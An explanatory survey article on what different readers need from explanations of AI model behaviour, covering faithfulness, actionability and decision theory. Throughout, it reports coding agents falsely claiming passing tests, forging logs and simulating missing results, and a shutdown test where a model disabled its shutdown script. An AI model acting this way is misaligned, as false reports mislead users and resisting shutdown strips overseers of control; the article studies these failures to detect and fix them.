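# What power users, developers and AI researchers need from explanations of model behaviour

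## Who reads explanations of an AI model, and what each reader can do with them

An explanation of an AI model's behaviour is an account of why the model produced a particular output, or why it tends to produce outputs of a certain kind. The field that develops these explanations is called interpretability or explainable AI. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) traces the field's two oldest audiences, developers and end users, to the expert systems of the late 1970s and early 1980s, which imitated a specialist's reasoning with explicit symbols and rules. Developers wanted explanations for testing, and end users wanted grounds for trust. A trace of the program's steps served neither group well, because developers often found the traces hard to interpret and end users did not recognise the reasoning in them.

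Explanations of large language models, the kind behind chatbots, have several kinds of reader. AI researchers study how models work. Model developers train or modify a model, and can change its data or its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does. Deployment engineers build products on a model, usually through an interface that hides the weights. Power users don't develop models or build products on them, but they use a model heavily and steer it with prompts, settings and tools. These four groups make up the technical audience, and they mostly read explanations in order to change something. End users use a model's output, or are affected by it, without building or configuring the system.

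### One false report and five readers

A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs commands to carry out a programming task. Suppose one fixes a bug and reports that all the tests pass, but its command log contains no test run.

Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, checked agents' final messages against their command logs for this and two related faults: running a destructive command without mentioning it, and editing files while saying almost nothing. Google's Gemini CLI committed one of the three in five of eighteen runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in two, while most of the fourteen configurations never did. The bare form of the failure therefore looks uncommon, but milder forms are fairly common. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, annotated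 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Often the agent had done real work but claimed too much for it. For example, one agent tested a plugin against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program, and the test finished in 19 milliseconds. The agent then told the user that the plugin would start without hanging, but it hung on the next try.

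An AI researcher who hears of the false test report will want to know why models do this and under what conditions. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) describes one trigger: when a file or web address is unavailable, agents simulate the result and answer confidently without mentioning the problem. A researcher can test this by removing the file and comparing what several models report. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, studied 20,574 coding sessions and collected 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The agent reported inaccurately on its own work in 22.58% of these episodes, and that share grew over time even as the overall rate of trouble fell. Tang and colleagues suggest that the rewards used in training may favour correct code and messages of completion, because honest reporting is harder to measure. This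 is a conjecture, since their logs contain no information about training.

A model developer can act on the conjecture. Developers want to know which training examples or which reward taught the model to announce success, and what would happen if those were changed. Yang and colleagues propose an evaluation for developers that keeps the record of the work fixed and varies only the report, which is overstated, accurate or excessively hedged. All three versions should get the same score for the task but different scores for the reporting. The excessively hedged version matters because a reward that only punished false claims would favour leaving things out. Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector of false claims may teach agents to evade it.

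A deployment engineer can't change the model's weights, so they first look for faults in everything around the model. The software that gives a model its tools and instructions is called a harness, and the same model can behave differently in two harnesses. In another of Parikh's tests, the user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. Gemini 3.5 Flash went along without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies inside Gemini CLI, and in all six inside a harness called OpenCode. Six replies per harness is weak evidence, but the engineer can replace the harness the same day, so it is worth checking first.

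A power user has to decide whether to accept a piece of work or send it back, and so needs to know whether the tests ran, on which version of the code, and what instruction to give next. *AgentSWE* (2026) studied coding agents that build and improve other agents. In its creation and optimisation tasks, nine final reports conflicted with the record, and in all nine the agent claimed to have completed the task. None of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure conflicted with it. In one of the nine, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output on both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. The sample is small, but these results suggest that a power user with limited time should check the claims of success.

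The end user may not know that an agent was involved in repairing the code. A clerk whose booking system runs that code wants to know whether today's bookings are right, and whom to tell if they are wrong. An account of reward design or the name of the harness would not help the clerk.

### What each reader can see and change

These questions differ largely because the readers have different access. White-box access is the ability to read a model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes a text. Researchers with this access may still be unable to see the training data, because a company can publish a model's weights and keep the data private. Deployment engineers and many power users have black-box access, which means they see only inputs and outputs, though a good log of these can be long and detailed. Most end users see a single output.

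Access to a log as well as the output can help a reader check whether an agent did what it claimed. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among complaints that users had filed about coding tools on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In 86 of them, the agent claimed an action or an investigation with no evidence of having performed it. In 53, it forged supporting evidence, such as a fake terminal log. These counts can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because people file complaints about failures that hurt them. Since an agent can forge a log, it matters who wrote the log. A reader may be unable to tell a forged test log from a real one using only the agent's text, but can look for the test command in the harness's own record of commands.

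Readers can often tell from a conversation that a model's self-report was false, but not why. When Tang and colleagues had a language model label the causes of each episode, 48.17% of the labels for inaccurate self-reports were "cannot determine". That figure is uncertain, because the model's labels matched the human experts' verdict on causes only 72% of the time. Tang and colleagues recommend richer records, such as snapshots of the project's state, which would help deployment engineers and power users. Finding a cause in the training data or the reward would still require a model developer's access.

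The position paper *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists five audiences, with an example of an action each might take and the type of output each would want. The table below builds on the paper's table.

| Reader | Usual access | Decisions open to them | Useful form of explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researcher | Weights and activations of open models, or of their own laboratory's; training data sometimes; prompts and outputs for the rest | Which hypothesis to test next; which method or evaluation to build | A claim about a mechanism, precise enough for others to test on further models |
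| Model developer | Weights, activations, training data, rewards, logs | Remove or add training data; change a reward; strengthen or suppress a behaviour; delay a release | Analysis down to single training examples; a located cause with a way to modify it |
| Deployment engineer | Prompts, tool definitions and logs; seldom weights | Change the system prompt, tools, permissions or harness; add a check; switch models | The reason for an error in this application, tied to log entries and versions |
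| Power user | Own prompts and settings; the transcript; sometimes a command log | Reword or split the task; restrict permissions; rerun; accept or reject the work | Which instruction, file or tool result led to the action, next to the record of it |
| End user | Usually the output alone | Rely on the output, override it, contest it, or ask a person | A short reason in everyday terms, with a way to check or appeal |

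The access column is new. Orgad and colleagues discuss access only in their text, where they observe that most interpretability methods need a model's weights and activations, while many of the most powerful models are proprietary. The new column separates researchers from developers, who share a row in the original, because an outside researcher may find the cause of a behaviour in an open model but have no control over the next training run. The power user is also an addition. The original's end-user row combines trusting or overriding an output with using an interface to steer the model, which are jobs for rather different people. This table omits policymakers and auditors, who mostly need summaries of whole systems for enforcing rules. It also has no separate row for domain experts such as doctors, who are classed by what they do with the model. A doctor who reads its diagnoses is an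 end user, and one who spends time refining its prompts is a power user.

### Why a job title is a poor guide

The entries describe usual cases, but exceptions are easy to find. A deployment engineer who runs an open model on the company's own servers has the weights. A model developer who writes code with a competitor's agent is a power user in that role and has only the transcript.

Preece and colleagues sorted people into communities according to their motive for wanting an explanation. In their scheme, developers want quality assurance, theorists want to advance the understanding of neural networks, ethicists want fairness and accountability, and users want help deciding whether and how to act on an output. One person can belong to several communities, and they give the example of an academic criminologist who builds a predictive tool, uses it in research and thinks about its effects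 on society. They also borrow software engineering's distinction between verification, which is checking that a team built the system right, and validation, which is checking that it built the right system. They argue that developers and theorists lean towards verification, and so towards explanations drawn from a model's inner workings, while users and ethicists care more about what the system does. They acknowledge that this may be an overgeneralisation, and the false test report is an exception to it, because the power user there does verification line by line with no view of the model's inner workings.

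Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object to roles more fundamentally, because a role combines what people know with what they need. An auditor may want the same instance-level detail as the model's creator but lack the creator's training in machine learning. Doctors and patients both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they can hardly use the same explanation. Their framework therefore describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal (the mathematics of training), instrumental (skill with the tools) or personal (tricks of the trade, lived experience), and it may concern machine learning, the subject of the data, or the wider social setting. The framework describes needs at three levels, with two broad goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives, such as debugging a model or contesting a decision, and five concrete tasks,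 such as judging whether one prediction is reliable.

Under this scheme, a typical power user has plenty of instrumental and personal knowledge of machine learning but perhaps little formal knowledge, a difference that a scale from novice to expert would miss. The scheme also reveals a weakness in the table above, which sorts readers by their position, meaning what they can see and change in a particular model. Two power users with identical access may need quite different explanations if one of them trained as a statistician. Position is still the better starting point when the aim is a decision, because even a knowledgeable reader can't retrain a model that belongs to someone else.

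### One output or many

An end user often has to decide whether to rely on one output or challenge it. Technical readers often need a cause that holds across many outputs, because their fixes affect all of them. A developer who removes training examples because of one false test report changes the model's behaviour on other tasks too, where a wrong diagnosis may do unnoticed harm.

An end user's need is no simpler than a developer's, because contesting a decision can take hard evidence that the prediction was unreliable or rested on something improper. The person who needs that evidence usually has the least access to it. Non-specialists can also help with debugging. Suresh and colleagues point out that people who use a model or are affected by it are often better placed than developers to notice errors, since developers typically do not suffer the consequences. An engineer's investigation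 of a general fault also usually begins with one strange output.

Different readers sometimes need the same explanation. For example, a bank might use a model to screen loan applications, and a refused applicant might suspect that the neighbourhood on the form counted against them. The applicant needs to know whether it did in order to contest the refusal, and the developer needs to know in order to repair the model. In Suresh and colleagues' terms, one task, detecting discriminatory behaviour, serves two objectives. The readers' needs differ only afterwards, when the applicant wants the case reopened and the developer wants to know how many other applicants the model treated the same way.

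### The main kinds of explanation

Five kinds of explanation come up repeatedly in work for technical readers. They differ in the access they require, how accurately they reflect what the model did (faithfulness), and whether they help anyone decide what to do (actionability).

Feature attribution scores each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. For images, the scores are usually shown as a saliency map. Preece and colleagues show a traffic photograph with colour on the regions that contributed most to the label "congested". For the coding agent, the parts would be words in the prompt or lines in a tool's output. Some methods compute the scores from the model's internals. Others estimate them by altering the input and observing how the output changes, so a deployment engineer can use them without access to the internals.

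Data attribution estimates which training examples caused a behaviour. One technique, influence functions, estimates how a model would change if a given example counted for more or less in training. Orgad and colleagues cite its use to find mislabelled examples. They also cite a 2025 robotics project that used it to discard harmful demonstrations and reached state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. Data attribution suits the model developer, who has the training data and can act on the results.

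A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. It is the easiest kind of explanation to read and requires no special tools. But readers see it only if the company that runs the model shows it, and some companies show a shortened rewrite instead. In the false test report example, a power user would search the chain of thought for the point where the agent decided to skip the tests.

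The last two kinds require activations, which a power user of a proprietary model can't access. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property from activations, such as whether the model is about to make an error. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many components, each meant to stand for one concept, so that a researcher can look for concepts nobody thought to test for. A researcher might train a probe to detect unsupported claims of success, or search a sparse autoencoder's components for one that becomes active when the agent makes such claims.

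## What makes an explanation faithful, and what makes it useful for a decision

Any of these kinds of explanation can be wrong about the model, or right but still give the reader nothing to act on. Suppose a power user asks the coding agent why it reported passing tests that it never ran, and the agent answers that it was relying on results from an earlier session. That answer is plausible, but the user can't tell from the wording whether it is true, and still has to decide whether to rerun the tests, rewrite the instructions or change agents.

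### Convincing explanations and accurate ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticized researchers for repeatedly conflating two properties of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

An explanation can easily be convincing without being faithful. A company could train a separate program on human-written explanations and use it to add an explanation to each of the model's outputs. These explanations would read well because the program learned from good examples, but nothing would tie them to the model's computation. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. Without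 an explanation, the judge would at least know that the reasoning was missing.

Even expert readers can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning just by reading it. To do so, they would have to already understand the model, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness.

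They also reject judging an explanation's faithfulness by whether people do better at a task with it than without it. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that colours the words in a text that supposedly mattered to the model. When the model's answer is correct, the system colours random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it colours random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to distrust answers explained by punctuation, and their performance improves. Yet every explanation is false, because what the system coloured had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

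*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an experiment in which participants judged, with a model's help, whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words picked out by a standard feature-attribution method raised their accuracy by about 10 percentage points. Highlighting random words raised it by about 7, and the margins of error overlap. The random highlights contained no information about the model, so that gain must have come from something else, perhaps from people reading more carefully or following the model's prediction more often.

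An end user deciding whether to accept one answer might be content with Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, because it reveals when the answer is wrong. But it would badly mislead a model developer. If the developer assumed the coloured words caused the errors and removed them from the training data, the errors would continue. Technical readers need faithfulness more than end users do because they intervene on the process that the explanation describes.

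### Why faithfulness comes in degrees

When Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the field, researchers mostly treated faithfulness as a yes-or-no property and tried to show that particular methods lacked it. They would find an input for which the explanation did not match the model's behaviour, and declare the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg thought this unproductive because every method will fail such a test. An explanation has to leave out information to be easier to read than the model itself, and for some inputs the missing information will matter.

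The strict standard also rests on doubtful assumptions. One is that two models that always make the same predictions must reason in the same way, so a faithful method should explain both identically. But two programs can sort every list correctly using different procedures, and a good explanation should distinguish them.

Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough to be useful, and they suggest two ways of grading it. The first is by model and task, since a method might reliably explain a model that judges the sentiment of film reviews but not one that answers questions. The second is by region of input, so that a reader can trust the explanation for certain kinds of case, or for a single case, without trusting the method everywhere. For the coding agent, an explanation might be faithful in short sessions with one tool but not in long sessions with many. The degree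 of faithfulness needed depends on what the reader will do next. A developer about to retrain a model needs more than an engineer deciding which log to open first.

Even a highly faithful explanation may not help. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. In their example, a map correctly highlights a lesion in a breast scan, but the radiologist has already found the lesion, and the map doesn't help with diagnosing it or deciding what to do about it.

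### Two dimensions of actionability

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability work actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards a goal outside interpretability. By an action, they mean a decision that people make in response to the insight and would not have made otherwise. If a developer was already going to remove a batch of training data, an explanation that traces the problem to that data does not lead to an action in this sense, because the developer's plan stays the same.

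They grade actionability on two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the work specifies an action, from a vague hope that it "could inform safety research" to instructions someone could carry out. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action is useful outside interpretability research.

Work can be low on both and still matter. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Geva and colleagues, which described certain layers of a language model as a store of keys and values, somewhat like a lookup table. The paper recommended no action, but it gave later researchers a place to look for the model's factual knowledge.

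Other work is concrete but has little validation. Orgad and colleagues include in this category some proposals for checking scientific models so that scientists can trust their predictions. With the coding agent, this would happen if researchers found a component that becomes active during false test reports and published code for suppressing it, but never measured whether false reports became rarer.

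Methods for editing a model's weights to correct a fact can rank high on both concreteness and validation. In 2022 Meng and colleagues used the lookup-table view to build such a method and showed that it worked. Orgad and colleagues want this sort of evidence to include a comparison with ordinary alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt or further training, which often steer a model's behaviour better than interpretability methods do. High validation with low concreteness hardly makes sense, because nobody can test an unspecified action.

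"Actionable" has an older meaning in this field, which can cause confusion. In research on algorithmic recourse, an explanation is actionable if a person can learn from it what to change to get a different result. For example, a refused loan applicant might learn that a higher income would have led to approval. The applicant adapts to the model, which stays the same. In Orgad and colleagues' sense, people can also use the explanation to change the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that recourse can fail even when the explanation is perfectly faithful. The bank's model might have approved the same applicant at a younger age, for instance, but nobody can act on that.

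### What an explanation is worth

Concreteness and validation help to sort research papers, but they don't measure how much a given explanation improves a given decision. Hullman argues that decision theory, the formal study of choice under uncertainty, already provides that measure (*Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*). The idea that information has a calculable value goes back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, according to *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026).

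To apply it, a researcher has to write down the possible states of the world, the prior probability of each, the actions open to the decision-maker, and a payoff for every combination of action and state. The explanation is a signal that may change the probabilities. Its value is the expected payoff of acting as well as possible with the signal, minus the expected payoff of acting as well as possible without it:

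value = Σₑ P(e) × maxₐ E[payoff of a | e] − maxₐ E[payoff of a]

Here e stands for each explanation the reader might receive and a for each available action.

Suppose the coding agent keeps reporting tests it never ran, and its developer has narrowed the cause to two candidates. One is bad training data, perhaps transcripts in which people announced success without running anything, and it has probability 0.6. The other, with probability 0.4, is the prompt template, the fixed text that software wraps around each request, which might demand a line about test results even when there are none. The developer has time for one fix. The right fix is worth 100 and the wrong one 0. With no explanation, the developer fixes the data, for an expected value of 60.

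An explanation might identify the true cause 80% of the time, whichever cause it is. It would then point to the data in 56% of cases, and the data would be at fault in those cases with probability 0.86. In the other 44% it would point to the template, which would be at fault with probability 0.73. Either way the developer does best to follow the explanation, so the expected payoff rises to 80 and the explanation is worth 20. An explanation that was always right would be worth 40.

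If the explanation is right only 60% of the time, it doesn't help the developer decide what to fix, even though it carries some information. When it points to the data, the developer's confidence in that cause rises from 60% to 69%, but the developer was going to fix the data anyway. When it points to the template, the two causes become equally likely, so fixing the template is no better than fixing the data. To be useful here, the explanation has to be right more than 60% of the time, or wrong so reliably that the developer can do the opposite of what it suggests.

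A perfectly faithful explanation can also be useless for a decision. Suppose a researcher finds the component that pushes the model towards writing "all tests pass", and confirms by experiment that switching it off stops the false reports. The explanation is faithful, but if the component behaves the same way whether the data or the template caused the false reports, the developer's probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4 and the expected payoff stays at 60. The finding might help with another decision, such as whether to suppress the component directly, but that would be a third action with its own payoff.

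The value of an explanation also depends on what the reader can change. Suppose a deployment engineer can't change the training data but can rewrite the template, or switch to another company's model for a payoff of 50 whatever the cause. Without an explanation, the engineer switches and expects 50. With the explanation that is right 80% of the time, the engineer rewrites the template when the explanation identifies it as the cause and switches otherwise, for an expected payoff of 60. The explanation is therefore worth 10 to the engineer, compared with 20 to the developer, and would be worth nothing to a power user who had only one option.

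These figures all assume that the reader knows how reliable the explanation is. Suppose the explanation is a fluent paragraph that is right half the time. An ideal developer would ignore it and still get 60 on average. A developer who finds it convincing and follows it would get 50 on average, 10 less than with no explanation. Guo and colleagues call the measured effect of an explanation on real people its behavioural value, and note that it can be negative.

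### What an ideal reader would gain

Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation computed from a model's input and output adds nothing for an ideal decision-maker who already has both. This decision-maker knows how everything in the data relates to the state of the world and has already drawn every conclusion the explanation could offer. Anyone who expects such explanations to help people is therefore assuming that people don't extract all the information in front of them.

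Guo and colleagues conclude that researchers should examine the task before they examine the explanation. They calculate how well an ideal reader could do with all the available information and subtract how well that reader could do with the prior probabilities alone. If the gap is small, no explanation will make much difference, and an experiment on that task would be uninformative. They then check how much of the gap people already close unaided. In two datasets where people classified the sentiment of product reviews, the explanations contained little that the participants had not already used, and the measured effect on accuracy was close to zero. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted this before anyone ran the study.

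The result holds only when the input and output fully determine the explanation. This is true if the model is fixed and the question is about the case at hand, such as whether a patient is ill. But developers often ask about the model itself. Two models can give the same reply to the same prompt for different internal reasons, so an explanation drawn from the activations can contain information that the prompt and reply do not. Hullman writes that the best an explanation can do is help people extract what is already implicit in a model's inputs and outputs. That seems too strong when a developer wants to know how the model was trained.

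In one demonstration of this kind, Guo and colleagues trained two models, one on data that included toxic comments and one on data without them, and asked an auditor which was which. The auditor, a language model standing in for a person, saw a text together with the most important components from a sparse autoencoder. Three components were enough in principle to convey nearly all the useful information, but the auditor's accuracy did not improve with one or two components, and it rose by 2 percentage points with three and by 4 with five. Much of the available information went unused, which suggests that the auditor needed training more than a better explanation. Because the auditor was not a person, the demonstration shows how to run the analysis but provides little evidence about human auditors.

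Hullman also complains that researchers often don't tell the people in their experiments how their answers will be scored. In the developer's example, a participant who thinks a needless change to the training data is a serious mistake will behave differently from one who thinks it is harmless. If the researchers score both participants by a third rule, a sensible decision can look like a failure to understand the explanation.

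Decision theory can't choose the task, and Hullman accepts that this choice remains subjective. Decision theory also needs a list of states, actions and payoffs. A developer with two suspected causes and one afternoon to investigate can write that list, but a researcher who has just found an unfamiliar structure inside a model usually can't. This causes much of the disagreement about research priorities.

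### Should research begin with tasks?

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published in December 2025, announced that the company's interpretability team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now starts with a goal that bears on making artificial general intelligence go well. It then picks a proxy task, a measurable problem on today's models where success would be real evidence of progress towards the goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought or training a probe, and develops more elaborate ones only when those fail.

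Regret over sparse autoencoders was much of the reason for this. The team spent much of 2024 on them and measured progress by how accurately they reconstructed a model's activations while using few components. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a given score meant for someone using the tool. The team learned more from practical tasks. It had predicted that classifiers built on these components would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools were useful for finding things that nobody had thought to look for, but the team decided that this did not justify so much of the field's effort.

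The team's work on shutdown shows how the simple methods can help explain and correct a model's behaviour. In a test, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a series of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought, without examining its activations, and found signs that it was struggling to reconcile two conflicting instructions. When they added a statement that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model complied every time. However, researchers at Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same instruction.

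One objection is that a search for measurable progress will miss the biggest discoveries. A commenter under the post argued that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for, or promised results within ten years. The team concedes that this may be right and that some researchers should follow their curiosity. But it argues that the field probably already has more curiosity-driven work than the results warrant, because researchers enjoy doing it. This is a judgement about one research community, and the team gives no figures for how many researchers do each kind of work.

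### The case for curiosity

Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, answered the DeepMind proposal with the story of Galileo's telescope. Around 1600, the glassmakers of Murano were making spectacles, which were very useful. Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope, impressed the Venetian Senate by showing it distant ships, and then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because people used to have only the human mind as an example of rational thought and now have a second example that they can take apart.

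A reader objected in the comments that Galileo was driven by the great questions of his time, not idle curiosity, and hoped the telescope would help answer them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about Copernicus. This brings Bau fairly close to Google DeepMind's team, which also allows open-ended exploration, provided that researchers stop after a fixed period (it aims for two weeks) and look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. Bau and the team still differ, largely over how long researchers can explore before naming such a task, which Galileo could not have done even though he had a question.

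The history of model editing partly supports Bau. Bau lists the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues under basic science, as work on fundamental questions of mechanism and meaning, while Orgad and colleagues list it among their examples of concrete, validated action. The paper drew on the lookup-table description, which came with no recommended action. A rule requiring every paper to state its use would have counted against that description. But the useful editing method followed only a year later, well within the ten years the DeepMind team is willing to wait. Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau, since they want the field to track actionability without demanding it of every project.

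### The case for definitions first

Moshkovitz and colleagues think the field invents methods too early, before deciding what an explanation is for or how to tell a good one from a bad one. They used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and found that 77% proposed a new method while 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve. They want researchers to state who an explanation is for, what they are claiming and what evidence would refute the claim. Otherwise, they argue, researchers end up with metrics that are "mathematically precise but practically meaningless". The DeepMind team's year of reconstruction scores is a good example.

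Deep learning succeeded with methods first and theory later, but Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that it had a clear signal of progress the whole time, because a new method either predicted better or didn't. Explanation research has no such signal, so trial and error may only add to the number of methods.

A pragmatist could respond that proxy tasks supply the missing signal, and that researchers can start using them before agreeing on what an explanation is. This seems right but incomplete. The developer in the worked example needs only the two causes and the payoffs, not a general theory of explanation, but somebody still has to specify the task precisely, which is part of the foundational work that Moshkovitz and colleagues are asking for. They also recommend testing automated metrics against performance on particular tasks, so the two camps would approve of many of the same experiments.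 The camps differ more sharply over a researcher who has an idea for a new method but no clear statement of its purpose, to whom the DeepMind team would give two weeks.

### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post by yogesh, argues that understanding a model and improving a metric are separate achievements, and that a field that tries to score both will end up scoring only the metric. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive. If it has to beat a quick change to the prompt, most of it will lose, including work that taught researchers something true. The post also criticises tools that use one language model to describe another's activations in words. Such a tool may look useful on a monitoring task, but nobody can trace which part of the activation led to the description, and the description may include thoughts that the other model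 never had.

The DeepMind team's best answer is that a task can test understanding. A researcher who claims to know why a model misbehaves can predict which small change to the prompt will stop the misbehaviour, and then try it. In a harder version, one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group tries to find it. Drawing on decision theory, Hullman similarly suggests asking participants for their probability estimates as well as their decisions, which would show whether they misunderstood the explanation or understood it but chose badly.

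These answers address the worry about what researchers measure, but not the worry about how much effort an explanation takes. Whether that effort is worthwhile depends on the reader. A power user who can fix a problem by rewriting a prompt has no reason to work out the mechanism behind it. The effort makes more sense for a researcher who wants to know whether the same fault will appear in the next model, but that work will get too little credit in a contest to fix today's model.

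### Whether the field has anything to show

All of these positions assume that explaining models is worth the effort, which many machine-learning researchers doubt. Potts (2025) responds to their doubts in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. Some think neural networks are too complex to understand, and Potts replies that biologists study even harder systems that nobody designed. Others think engineering needs results more than theories, but Potts argues that structural engineers would not want to do without a model of wind shear.

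Potts lists improvements that came from interpretability, in response to sceptics who say there have been none. For example, the discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that help it pick up patterns from its prompt, led to better designs for a rival type of network. Potts also counts the informal analysis engineers do to find out why a network behaves strangely, and says that all major innovations in AI have come from such analysis. The sceptics can hardly be right on that definition, because it covers almost any careful look at a model.

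Potts applies a stricter standard to safety, and concedes that interpretability had not come close to delivering there. The example is the extreme sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 2025. People noticed it in the model's behaviour, found the causes through free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, nobody used the model's internals. But if informal analysis counts as interpretability when it improves a network's design, it should count here too. Only a narrower claim holds, that methods using a model's internals had no public success of this kind by August 2025. The label matters little to technical readers, since an engineer with a sycophantic model needs to find the cause, by whatever method.

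The concession is also dated. In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term programme of fully understanding neural networks. Most of its effort now goes to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science. This seems to support the pragmatists, but one of Lindsey's reasons for the change complicates their advice to try the simplest method first. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini's behaviour in the shutdown test. If it stops being enough, developers will need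 tools that read activations, which take years to build.

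## What developers and researchers say they need: interviews and surveys

Most arguments about what the field should work on come from people who develop explanation methods. Surveys and interviews also include other people, such as engineers who apply the methods or build products on models. These people can report what they wanted from an explanation, what they tried and where they got stuck.

### A survey of people who had used explanations

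Moshkovitz and colleagues asked researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of the 43 people who replied, nine had worked only with models simple enough to read directly, so the main results cover the other 34. Twenty-four of those worked in academia and six in industry. Respondents could give several answers to each question.

| Question | Share of the 34 respondents |
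|---|---|
| What was the explanation for? | Understanding patterns in data 58.8%; increasing trust 58.8%; debugging or improving the model 52.9%; complying with regulations 8.8% |
| Who was it for? | Machine-learning researchers and practitioners 61.8%; experts in other fields 50.0%; non-experts 29.4% |
| Why this method? | Easy to implement or well documented 52.9%; popular 47.1%; backed by rigorous research 29.4%; convenient interface for the end user 23.5% |
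| How did you check that it was correct? | Comparison with expert knowledge 44.1%; sanity checks 38.2%; a quantitative metric 35.3%; a user study 11.8%; no check 23.5% |
| What was difficult? | Knowing how to check an explanation's quality 44.1%; understanding the results or explaining them to end users 44.1%; fitting the method into existing work 38.2%; computing resources or data 29.4%; choosing parameters 26.5%; choosing a method 23.5% |
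| Did it help? | Significantly 44.1%; moderately 32.4%; slightly 14.7%; not at all 2.9% |

More than half of the respondents wanted to debug or improve a model, which usually requires a faithful explanation. Yet their most common check was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument. This check could mislead someone who is debugging, because a faulty model may reason in a way that no expert would, and a faithful explanation of the fault would fail the check. Five respondents ran no check because the explanation agreed with their expectations.

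Only ten respondents said they chose their method because rigorous research supported it, while 18 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that the field puts convenience ahead of soundness. But 15 respondents did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and someone who can't tell which method is more accurate might reasonably pick the one with better documentation.

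In Moshkovitz and colleagues' review of 617 conference papers, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and about 17% proposed a new metric, but only 11% included a user study. A language model classified the papers by what they claimed, without judging quality, so some of the faithfulness tests may be weak. Its answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of 25 spot checks. Moshkovitz and colleagues think practitioners ignore the published metrics because nobody has shown that a better score leads to better work.

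The papers also focused on different methods from those most respondents had used. Concept-based explanations, which include sparse autoencoders, were the main topic of 31% of the papers, and feature attribution was the main topic of 18%. Among respondents, 70.6% had used feature attribution and 29.4% had used concept-based explanations. Data attribution was rare in both groups, at about 2% of papers and 8.8% of respondents.

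### Debugging, with and without explanation tools

Even before today's language models, engineers in several industries used explanation tools mainly to debug and develop their models, according to *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2020).

For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 people who build or study language technology, ten of them from industry. Most wanted explanations to justify a model's outputs to users or clients, and some wanted them for debugging. They said a useful explanation reflects what the model actually does and is easy to understand. One gave the example of "pointing out data samples that influence wrong decisions". But all 15 relied on feature attribution, most often the methods SHAP and LIME, which don't provide information about training data.

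Eleven of the 15 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. This is compatible with the survey, where 26 of 34 respondents said explanations had helped significantly or moderately, because a tool can help with a project and still fall short of what its user wanted. Dhaini and colleagues' interviewees also had a newer problem, as large language models were too big for their usual methods to be practical. Existing toolkits mostly covered classification, where a model assigns a text to one of a few categories, and interviewees wanted versions for models that write text.

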